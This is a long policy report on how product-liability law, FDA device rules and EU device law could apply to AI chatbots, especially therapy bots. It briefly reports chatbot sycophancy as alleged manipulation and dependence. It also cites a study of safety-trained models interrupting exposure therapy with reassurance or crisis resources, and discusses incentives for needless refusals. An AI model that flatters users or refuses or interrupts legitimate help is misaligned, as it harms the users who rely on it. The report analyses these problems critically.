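Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. He accused them of ignoring safety warnings and letting a dangerous product reach millions of Floridians (Kampmark 2026, *Defective Products*). He also wants the court to declare ChatGPT and Altman a public nuisance, and OpenAI has tried to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). Public nuisance is a legal claim against conduct that interferes with a community's health or safety. It would let Florida seek a remedy for the public without proving each user's injury, but courts disagree about extending it to products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021, when it overturned a judgment against an opioid manufacturer.

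Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, particularly to parents. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These are largely consumer-protection claims, so the states can challenge misleading statements without first proving that ChatGPT is a defective product.

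The states want penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

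### New Jersey's bill

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products rather than services. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. A provider would have a duty to ensure that using its chatbot does not injure the user. It could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, and even if the user had obtained the chatbot from another company.

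New Jersey's bill, A5607, would cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as customer-service and productivity bots. California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots are narrower. A5607 would also apply to businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available, so a furniture shop that rents a chatbot for its website might be held responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

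Other provisions do not depend on anyone being hurt. They would:

- ban the sale of chat logs, restrict their use for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limit their retention to two years;
- restrict the use of children's personal data;
- prevent providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice.

The state could collect $5,000 for each violation of these requirements, and users could sue for actual damages and legal costs. The data limits also address manipulation, because a company that cannot profile users from what they confide has less information to exploit them with.

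The bill is based on a model from three advocacy groups: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns for children. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a version of that model, adds a duty to design safely. This duty covers features that are reasonably likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors, as well as death and psychiatric injury.

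The bill's wording leaves open whether liability requires a defect. Ordinary strict liability does, but a court could read the bill's duty to prevent injury literally and not require one. If a chatbot suggested a sensible exercise and the user sprained a knee, the user would lose under the ordinary tests but might win under a literal reading of the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill with nearly the same language, suggests a milder reading. It would apply strict liability to chatbots in the same way as to other products, so a court might still require a defect. The trade association NetChoice, opposing a bill with similar wording, argues that the bill would impose "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms" and leaves unclear whether a provider is liable when a user ignores warnings. NetChoice also fears that the definition of a chatbot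 could cover search engines and autocomplete. New Jersey legislators could answer much of this criticism by adding an explicit defect requirement and narrowing the definition.

A5607's sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. To become law, it would still need to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is more lenient towards companies that take care. It would impose $20,000 penalties for failing to prevent certain harms, but would give companies a defence if they had made reasonable efforts.

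### The federal AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a national version in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product-liability claims in federal court. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

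### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has already decided that software is a product. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a law from 1985, covers AI systems whether people install them or use them through the cloud, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

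A similar dispute about words could still arise, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot provider might compare a bad answer to the newspaper's advice. The injured user could reply that the fault lies in the software that generated the answer.

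Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider that makes its chatbot dangerously flattering in an update therefore cannot rely on the safety of the original version. Courts must also consider a system's ability to keep learning after release. However, nobody has to reassess the chatbot before an update goes out, so the directive does not impose full change control.

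The directive also makes causation easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Compensation can cover psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Loneliness or a habit of asking a chatbot about every decision would not normally qualify.

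Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products that companies place on the market after that date. If a state misses the deadline, people will mostly have to rely on its existing law, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, so early claimants may have to show that a new model or a major update counts as a new product.

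### What product liability requires

The table compares product liability with the eight duties. It assumes that the law treats the chatbot as a product.

| Duty | Does product liability supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | Partly. Companies must warn about known dangers, and A5607 would restrict claims of professional advice. |
| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | Partly. A manipulative feature can be a defect, but only if it causes an injury. |
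| 3. Testing before release | No direct duty, though a company without test records will find a lawsuit harder to defend. |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | No regular reports. Lawsuits can reveal internal records. |
| 5. Change control | Partly in the EU, where companies answer for defective updates. Nobody has to reassess the product first. |
| 6. Crisis response | Partly. Plaintiffs can argue that a missing crisis protocol is a defect. |
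| 7. Liability and remedy | Yes. |
| 8. Continuity and access | No. A company may withdraw a product. |

### Acting after the injury

Product liability gives injured people a realistic route to compensation, which entertainment law rarely does. But a court usually examines a product's design only after somebody has been hurt.

Supporters can reply that companies change their behaviour before they lose a case. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* advises developers that thorough, documented safety testing will put them in a much better position in court. Lawyers will also seek internal safety evaluations and records of known risks, which the public might otherwise never see. That evidence may stay private when a case settles, as *Garcia* did, because a settlement can end the lawsuit before trial.

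Courts can sometimes intervene earlier. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend claimed he had used ChatGPT to harass her and was likely to do so again (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order may have protected her from further harm, but it did not require OpenAI to test how ChatGPT responds to other stalkers.

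### Harm that is spread thinly

Product liability works best for a serious injury to an identifiable person, but much of what concerns alignment researchers about sycophancy looks more like small harms spread across many people. Suppose an update makes a chatbot agree slightly too readily, and ten million people become a little worse at apologising or a little more confident in bad investments. The total harm could be large, but hardly anyone would have lost enough to hire a lawyer, and almost nobody could prove that the chatbot was responsible.

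Class actions can combine small claims, but class members must have enough in common, and every chatbot conversation is different. State lawsuits are more promising because an attorney general can seek penalties and design changes on behalf of the public. Fixed penalties such as those in A5607 also help, though they apply to violations of its requirements, not to flattery in general.

### Needless refusals

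Strict liability might also make chatbots less useful, because a provider pays when a conversation ends in injury but earns little extra when it gives good advice. If ChatGPT helps a thousand people understand their symptoms and seriously misleads one, that person could sue OpenAI, while the others would pay it nothing more. Refusing all medical questions may cost OpenAI the least, but it would hurt people who cannot easily see a doctor.

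The risk-benefit test offers some protection against this, because jurors must consider what users would lose under a safer design. A company can argue that a chatbot that refuses to discuss illness or despair would do more harm than good. Refusing can also be dangerous, and a user who mentions suicide and is told only that the chatbot cannot help may have a claim too. Competition is another check, since people will leave an assistant that answers too few questions.

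These protections depend on courts requiring a defect. Read literally, A5607 would make a provider liable for an injury even if the same design had helped many other people, which would give the provider a much stronger reason to refuse requests.

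## Therapy chatbots as medical devices at the FDA

The FDA can keep a product off the market until its maker supplies the evidence the agency demands, whereas courts in most product-liability cases act only after someone has been hurt. The FDA has this power only over medical devices, and it has not yet authorised any generative chatbot (one that composes its own replies) to treat a mental illness.

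### How software becomes a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its purpose. A product qualifies if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Software can qualify without being part of a physical machine. Congress has excluded some software, including functions that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to any disease.

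The FDA judges what a maker intends from evidence that can include the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). A disclaimer saying "not a medical device" therefore counts as evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells fitness wristbands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA answered that it had a medical purpose because measuring blood pressure is so closely tied to diagnosing hypertension.

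Some software meets the definition of a medical device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. One example is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious. The agency calls this enforcement discretion, and it can later decide to enforce the rules.

### Two sentences about the same chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot called Wren. It runs on a large language model and uses exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. The company is choosing between two advertisements:

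- "Wren helps you unwind and manage everyday stress."
- "Wren uses CBT to treat generalised anxiety disorder."

The first sentence fits the FDA's general wellness policy, which the agency revised in January 2026. The policy covers low-risk products that makers offer only for general wellness, and it lists stress management as an example. The second sentence is a claim to treat a specific disorder, which makes Wren a device even though its code is unchanged.

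The policy even allows some references to chronic conditions, if the product promotes a healthy lifestyle that is known to help with them. The FDA's examples have included a tracker of sleep, work and exercise that "may help living well with anxiety".

Wren could still fail the low-risk requirement under the first advertisement. A product that could endanger its users without the controls that apply to devices doesn't meet that requirement, even if it makes only wellness claims. A chatbot that might encourage a user's suicidal thoughts is arguably such a product, but the FDA has not explained how the requirement applies to generative chatbots.

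Speakers disagreed about this at a November 2025 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, defended the wellness category. His company's app, Ash, talks with people about stress and relationships and repeatedly tells them that it cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection seems right for chatbots but not for a breathing timer, which does the same thing whatever its user feels.

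### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. Makers of other devices generally use one of three routes to market.

In the first route, called a 510(k) after a section of the Act, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. If a device of low or moderate risk has no such predecessor, the maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA creates a new device type with its own requirements. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison with an older product.

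A generative therapy chatbot would probably need a De Novo request, at least the first time. The FDA has authorised computerised behavioural therapy before, but that therapy supplemented a patient's usual care and did not use AI. A chatbot that replaces the therapist and generates its own responses raises new questions.

Makers of later chatbots might then use the cheaper 510(k) route by claiming that their products are equivalent to the first. Zuckerman told the committee that this route would be inappropriate and that makers should have to run randomised trials. She has a point, because two language models can have the same purpose and similar descriptions yet respond very differently to a suicidal message.

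### What a device maker must do

The evidence for a therapy chatbot must match what its maker claims it does. Many people with depression improve when they receive any kind of attention, so the FDA typically expects a randomised trial that compares the chatbot with a convincing sham app. The sham looks similar and takes as much of the patient's time, but leaves out the therapeutic ingredient.

The maker must also run a quality system, a set of procedures for designing and testing the device, handling complaints and correcting faults. For Wren, the company would have to list hazards such as a missed suicidal message, decide how to control each one and keep records showing that the controls work. FDA inspectors can ask to see those records.

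After a device is released, its maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. The maker must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The malfunction rule works better for a pump that stops than for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because a flattering reply to a delusional patient may be what the model's training made likely. The company has to recognise such a reply as a malfunction before reporting it.

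A significant change to a device normally requires another submission to the FDA, but the agency can approve specified changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, the tests the maker will run and the results the changed device must achieve. Wren's maker might plan to replace the language model every six months, provided that the new version recognises at least as many suicidal messages in a fixed test as the old one and agrees with no more false beliefs. The plan would let the maker release a new version without another review only if it met both conditions.

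Neither entertainment law nor product liability makes a company test an update before people use it.

### The committee and the hypothetical chatbot

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical product. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a prescription chatbot that imitates a human therapist to treat major depression in adults aged 22 or over. The patient has a diagnosis, has refused ordinary therapy, and would use the chatbot alone at home.

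The panel saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas or on long waiting lists. It wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, because substance use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. It also wanted the clinician and patient to agree in advance on what to do if the symptoms get worse. Members suggested a button that connects the user to human help with one tap.

The panel thought comparing chatbot users with patients on a waiting list might not be an adequate test. It wanted trials to enroll representative patients, measure both their symptom scores and how well they function, and count the dangerous messages the chatbot missed. Members suggested that evaluation begin under a clinician's supervision and proceed in steps.

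They asked for monitoring after release to cover declining performance, overuse and drift away from the approved purpose. They also wanted labels to state that the therapist is an AI and warn against excessive use. One member, Tom Maddox, doubted that reminders would be enough, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. He thought regulators might need to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

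The FDA then varied the product:

| Variant | The panel's view |
|---|---|
| Sold over the counter to people with a diagnosis of depression | Conceivable for mild cases, with proof that it works as well as supervised use |
| Sold over the counter, and diagnoses depression itself | Much riskier, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidality |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest of the three, requiring very strong evidence |
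| Prescribed to people aged 21 or under | Needs designs for each age group, large paediatric trials and continuous clinical oversight |

Members were strongly uncomfortable with over-the-counter or autonomous use by children. They also worried that poorer families might get care from a chatbot while others got it from a person.

The advice does not bind the FDA, and the meeting did not cover general-purpose assistants. The hypothetical patient refuses therapy but has a prescription, a doctor and an emergency plan, while a ChatGPT user may have none of these.

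### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot shows why the panel cared about comparison groups. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

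Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot, and the advantage remained at eight weeks. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) gave the trial the top rating for strength of evidence. The FDA would probably be harder to satisfy. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, and people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of hope or of having something to talk to. An FDA-style sham control might be a friendly chatbot that discusses hobbies for the same number of hours.

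Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, told the committee that staff monitored all messages in near real time during the trial. They intervened 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for a supervised chatbot trained on expert-written material than for Therabot without supervision or any other chatbot.

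Jacobson warned the FDA against approving chatbots for one diagnosis at a time, because many patients have several conditions. This makes clinical sense, but a maker that claims its chatbot treats more conditions needs broader evidence.

### The FDA's list of authorised devices

By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from a mental-health app company, found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among them. The closest authorised products are digital treatments such as Motivista, which the FDA cleared in July 2026 for some symptoms of schizophrenia but which does not hold AI conversations.

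The US health department went further, telling the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. That may be slightly too broad. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, cites a cleared product from UpDoc that speaks to patients through an AI voice agent. However, the agent has only a limited role, and the product does not provide therapy.

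### Assessing a chatbot like a clinician

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on all generative AI devices. The paper says that it is not guidance and changes no policy. In it, the agency asks 26 questions, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises.

The paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting without supervision. A chatbot that explains what CBT is would rank low on both measures, while one that told a patient to stop taking lithium would rank much higher. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients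 may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise mistakes.

The FDA's main proposal is to assess a chatbot's competency, loosely as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Because nobody can test every conversation a chatbot might have, its maker would start with benchmarks, reusable sets of test questions that check clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example with actors playing patients, or by running the software on real cases without letting it affect care.

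A competency test needs a pass mark. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA suggested comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with the median clinician in practice. The second standard would be easier to meet, and could be defended as reflecting the care patients actually receive. But a chatbot could repeat one mistake with a million patients, while a mediocre therapist sees perhaps thirty people a week and has colleagues who make different mistakes.

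The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would get useful products to patients sooner, and some faults appear only in long use anyway. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this approach before but been reluctant to follow it in practice. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that makers should analyse possible drift before release, because the FDA too often approves a product first and evaluates the problems later. The monitoring would have to detect rare disasters quickly, but a company may never learn of a suicide that follows a missed warning.

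Many device makers will rent a language model from a larger company. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could cite with permission. The agency also asked how device makers can detect and respond to a supplier's updates. Contracts that require notice of updates, or let the device maker keep using an old version, would help, because a change control plan covers only the changes the device maker knows about.

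Covington also points out that the FDA did not say which generative functions count as devices, a large omission. The paper could therefore lead to excellent tests for a chatbot whose maker presents it as a therapist, while a similar chatbot goes untested because its maker does not.

### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported ranking risk in two ways but asked the FDA to leave out software that does not legally count as a device. According to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine providers, favoured change control plans, accountability for manufacturers and supervised trial schemes run by federal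 and state authorities.

Patient advocates, by contrast, have pushed for oversight to cover more products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots regardless of how companies market them.

Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, as Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports. States license doctors and therapists, while the FDA regulates products, and an AI therapist resembles both a therapist and a product. The FDA expressly left open the question of its legal powers. Formal guidance may take years. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and completed important guidance only years later.

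### A pilot that skips authorisation

Some patients can already use generative AI therapy under FDA oversight. In its TEMPO pilot, the agency lets selected companies offer devices without premarket authorisation to people in a Medicare programme for chronic conditions. In return, the companies must collect and report data on how patients fare. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether these devices work for the uses in the pilot.

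One participant, the London company Limbic, offers Medicare patients with depression or anxiety a service called Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent phones them for 20-minute CBT sessions. Clinicians review the sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. To join the pilot, Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Another participant, SonderMind, offers an app to accompany therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use it.

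The pilot resembles the supervised start that the committee preferred. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says that the FDA plans to admit at most ten makers for behavioural health and that patients must give enhanced consent. But data from everyday use will be hard to interpret without a comparison group, since many episodes of depression end on their own. The results will therefore be more informative about safety than about whether the AI helped patients get better.

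### General-purpose models that behave like devices

ChatGPT can act like a medical product even if its makers don't call it one. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3, two popular models at the time. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's criteria for software that supports clinical decisions without being a device, then asked them about preventive care and emergencies.

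Both models kept to the criteria when answering questions about preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's resembled device output, for example because they gave specific directions when time was short. Instructing the models to avoid device-like output was therefore unreliable.

These answers do not by themselves make GPT-4 a device, because its legal status depends on what the company intends. The answers aren't necessarily bad either, since a bystander at a cardiac arrest needs directions more than an explanation of regulatory status. The study is indirectly relevant to therapy chatbots, because a provider may promise that its assistant won't practise medicine and be unable to keep that promise.

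### When general safety training gets in the way

A chatbot that is safe in ordinary conversation can still be bad at therapy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested four models on 250 prolonged exposure therapy scenarios and 146 cognitive behavioral therapy exercises. In prolonged exposure, a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder repeatedly describes the traumatic memory, under guidance, until it becomes less frightening. Distress during the session is part of the treatment.

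The models did very well at acknowledging patients' feelings. In the most severe scenarios, however, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They tended to soothe or reassure the patient, or insert crisis resources, when a therapist would have continued the exercise. This can confirm the patient's fear that the memory is too dangerous to face.

Other language models did the scoring and no patients took part, so the study cannot show how often this would harm anyone. Caution may also be right for a general-purpose assistant, which has no information about whether the user has a therapist, a diagnosis or access to a gun. But the study is a strong reason to test a chatbot for its particular purpose, as the FDA does. Requiring every chatbot to show a hotline number whenever someone mentions death would improve many conversations but disrupt some treatments.

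### Woebot and the cost of authorisation

Woebot is an example of what this testing can cost a company. The chatbot launched in 2017 and delivered CBT exercises to about 1.5 million people, mostly using replies its staff wrote in advance. In 2021 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a version for postpartum depression, which speeds up review but does not authorise the product.

Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said the agency had not worked out how to regulate the large language models the company wanted to adopt.

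Trials, quality staff and years without sales cost far more than FDA fees. In the fiscal year when Woebot closed, the standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k), $162,235 for a De Novo request and $540,783 for premarket approval, with large reductions for small firms. Meanwhile, people could talk to ChatGPT about their depression for free, and OpenAI didn't have to prove that doing so helped them.

Authorisation doesn't guarantee an income either. Pear Therapeutics obtained FDA authorisation for apps that treat addiction and insomnia, but went bankrupt in 2023 after struggling to persuade insurers to pay for them. Woebot's closure is therefore weaker evidence that the FDA requires too much than that the present boundary puts a company at a disadvantage for making a medical claim it is willing to test.

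### What device law requires

The table assumes that the FDA has authorised the chatbot and enforces the rules in full.

| Duty | Does US device law supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | Mostly. Labels must be truthful about purpose and limits, and the FDA can require disclosure that the therapist is an AI. |
| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | Partly. The FDA can weigh overuse as a risk, but no rule bans engagement features. |
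| 3. Testing before release | Yes, usually with clinical evidence for the particular purpose. |
| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | Yes. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. |
| 5. Change control | Yes. Significant changes need a new submission or an approved plan. |
| 6. Crisis response | Mostly. The FDA can make it a condition of authorisation for a therapy device. |
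| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly. Patients must rely on state law, and premarket approval can block their claims. |
| 8. Continuity and access | No. A maker may stop selling a device, as Woebot's users discovered. |

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval bars many state-law claims over a device's design. Because 510(k) clearance generally does not bar these claims, the route with the most demanding review could leave an injured patient with the weakest claim. Abrams warned the committee that companies might use FDA authorisation of an autonomous therapist to shield themselves from liability.

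### Staying outside the category

Device law imposes more of the eight duties than entertainment law or product liability does, and its requirements for testing and change control are the most complete so far. Few of the people who need that protection get it. In a study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health, but in practice the FDA does not regulate those conversations as long as providers disclaim medical use.

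The FDA could rely less on what providers say their chatbots are for. Its rules allow it to consider a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as it did with Whoop. A chatbot that remembers a user's symptoms, schedules weekly sessions and sets CBT homework looks like a therapist even if its website says "wellness". Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* goes further, arguing that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the very idea of intended use.

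But if use alone were enough to make a chatbot a device, almost every assistant would become one, and providers might respond by refusing to discuss sadness. A narrower approach would regulate features designed to deliver treatment and leave incidental conversations to other laws, such as the state laws on AI therapy. It would cover the products that most resemble Wren, but not ChatGPT's ordinary replies to someone after a terrible week. It would also give the FDA many more products to review, and Zuckerman already doubts that an understaffed agency can keep up with devices that constantly change.

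## A stroke-recovery chatbot under EU device law: how design choices change its class

EU device law, like US law, starts from what the maker intends its product to do. It then sorts medical software into four classes, with stricter checks as the risk increases. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Milo Marsfeldt of Aalborg University and six colleagues examined how design choices could move a chatbot into and between these classes. Their example is a chatbot that stroke survivors receive when they leave hospital. It answers health questions, monitors recovery and encourages people to follow their treatment.

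### How the researchers worked

Two human-computer interaction researchers who had helped develop such a chatbot in the Czech Republic wrote ten design questions, including whether the chatbot volunteers advice and what it does when a user discloses thoughts of self-harm. For each question, they listed alternative designs and judged them against the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), EU data-protection law and the AI Act. Four legal scholars independently reviewed the analysis and commented in writing. The group agreed after three rounds of this process, and in the last round a stroke clinician checked that the results were medically plausible.

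The result is a careful legal opinion. No regulator ruled on any of the designs, and the researchers accept that other assessors might disagree. The reviewers appear to be co-authors of the study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be. The study covered only stroke, and the same design might carry more or less risk for people with another illness.

### Two identical sticks

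The MDR applies to a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. The researchers give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory if it is intended for an ice lolly but a medical device if it is intended for holding down a patient's tongue during an examination.

Whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what the maker claims it does, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the official guidance. Marsfeldt and colleagues give more weight to the setting in which people use it. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, advises that software almost always needs a case-by-case assessment. The manufacturer must carry out this assessment, so the company that first judges whether a chatbot is a device would also bear the costs of that classification.

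### Rule 11 and the four classes

The MDR has 22 classification rules, and Rule 11 usually decides the class of software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or make surgery necessary, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if an error about vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

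| Class | The researchers' example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | A general-purpose chatbot | Nobody, under the MDR |
| I | A fertility calculator based on validated algorithms | The maker, which keeps technical documentation and certifies itself |
| IIa | Software that lists recommended cancer treatments from a patient's history | A notified body, in a limited review of the documents |
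| IIb | An app that detects abnormal heartbeats and contacts clinicians | A notified body, in a wider review with audits |
| III | Image analysis that guides treatment of an acute stroke | A notified body, in a comprehensive review with full audits |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. It examines the maker's quality system and clinical evidence from class IIa upwards, so class IIa is the lowest class in which an outsider reviews the chatbot. A strict reader of Rule 11 might put the cancer software in the examples higher than IIa, because a wrong choice of cancer treatment can kill.

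### One chatbot in four roles

To compare roles, the researchers assume that the chatbot is not connected to a hospital and does not target a particular disease. They then ask how its classification changes as it takes on more medical authority.

As an assistant, the chatbot only passes on existing information. For example, when a user asks what time to take her anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, it replies that her medical record lists noon. The chatbot is probably not a medical device in this role, even though the answer is personal. But if she says she takes the drug in the morning and it answers, "No, you are supposed to take that at noon," it is correcting her treatment and may have become a medical device.

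As an educator, the chatbot might tell a user who asks about aphasia that it is a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke. This resembles a health encyclopedia and normally falls outside the MDR. The chatbot comes closer to being a device when it applies its explanations to the user's own symptoms.

A chatbot that acts as a coach and encourages healthy behaviour, for example by saying "30 minutes of exercise a day is good for your well-being", can also stay outside the MDR. But if the maker offers the same advice to help stroke survivors manage their condition, the MDR probably applies, and the maker must consider whom the advice could hurt, such as a survivor who also has anorexia. Whether the advice is personalised doesn't settle the question, because general advice can also serve a medical purpose.

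A chatbot designed to act as a clinical expert answers questions such as whether the user can drink wine with her stroke medication. Because it must consider drug interactions and her treatment to answer, it generally falls in class IIa or higher. If a wrong answer could cause a fatal bleed, Rule 11 points towards class III.

If the maker intends a chatbot to fill several roles, the most consequential one determines how the whole product is classified. The product's name does not settle its role. An "AI doctor" that only gives general explanations may still count as an educator, and a modestly named app may count as a clinician. An occasional answer outside the intended role does not change the chatbot's status, but repeated ones can lead a regulator to reassess it. This is hard to apply to language models because, as Weissman and colleagues found, a maker cannot rely on instructions to keep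 a model in its role.

### How directly an answer guides action

An educational chatbot might say, "Facial drooping and arm weakness may indicate a stroke," or it might tell a user that if she has these symptoms, she may be having a stroke and should seek emergency care. Both answers rest on the same medical knowledge. But a chatbot that its maker designed to assess the symptoms users report and direct them to care is performing triage, which is a medical purpose.

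A chatbot that counts as a device because it guides action in this way is normally at least class IIa. Having a clinician review its answers can keep it out of a higher class but cannot lower it to class I.

This gives makers a reason to prefer vague answers, although a direct answer is much better for a man whose face is drooping. They can partly avoid the problem, because merely encouraging users to contact a clinician does not make a chatbot a device. A standard notice telling anyone with these symptoms to call an ambulance would probably protect users without making the chatbot a device. Less obvious symptoms are harder to handle this way, because a useful answer depends on follow-up questions.

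### Unprompted advice

Volunteering advice does not make a chatbot a device either, but it can strengthen the impression that the maker intends to influence treatment. Much depends on what prompts the advice:

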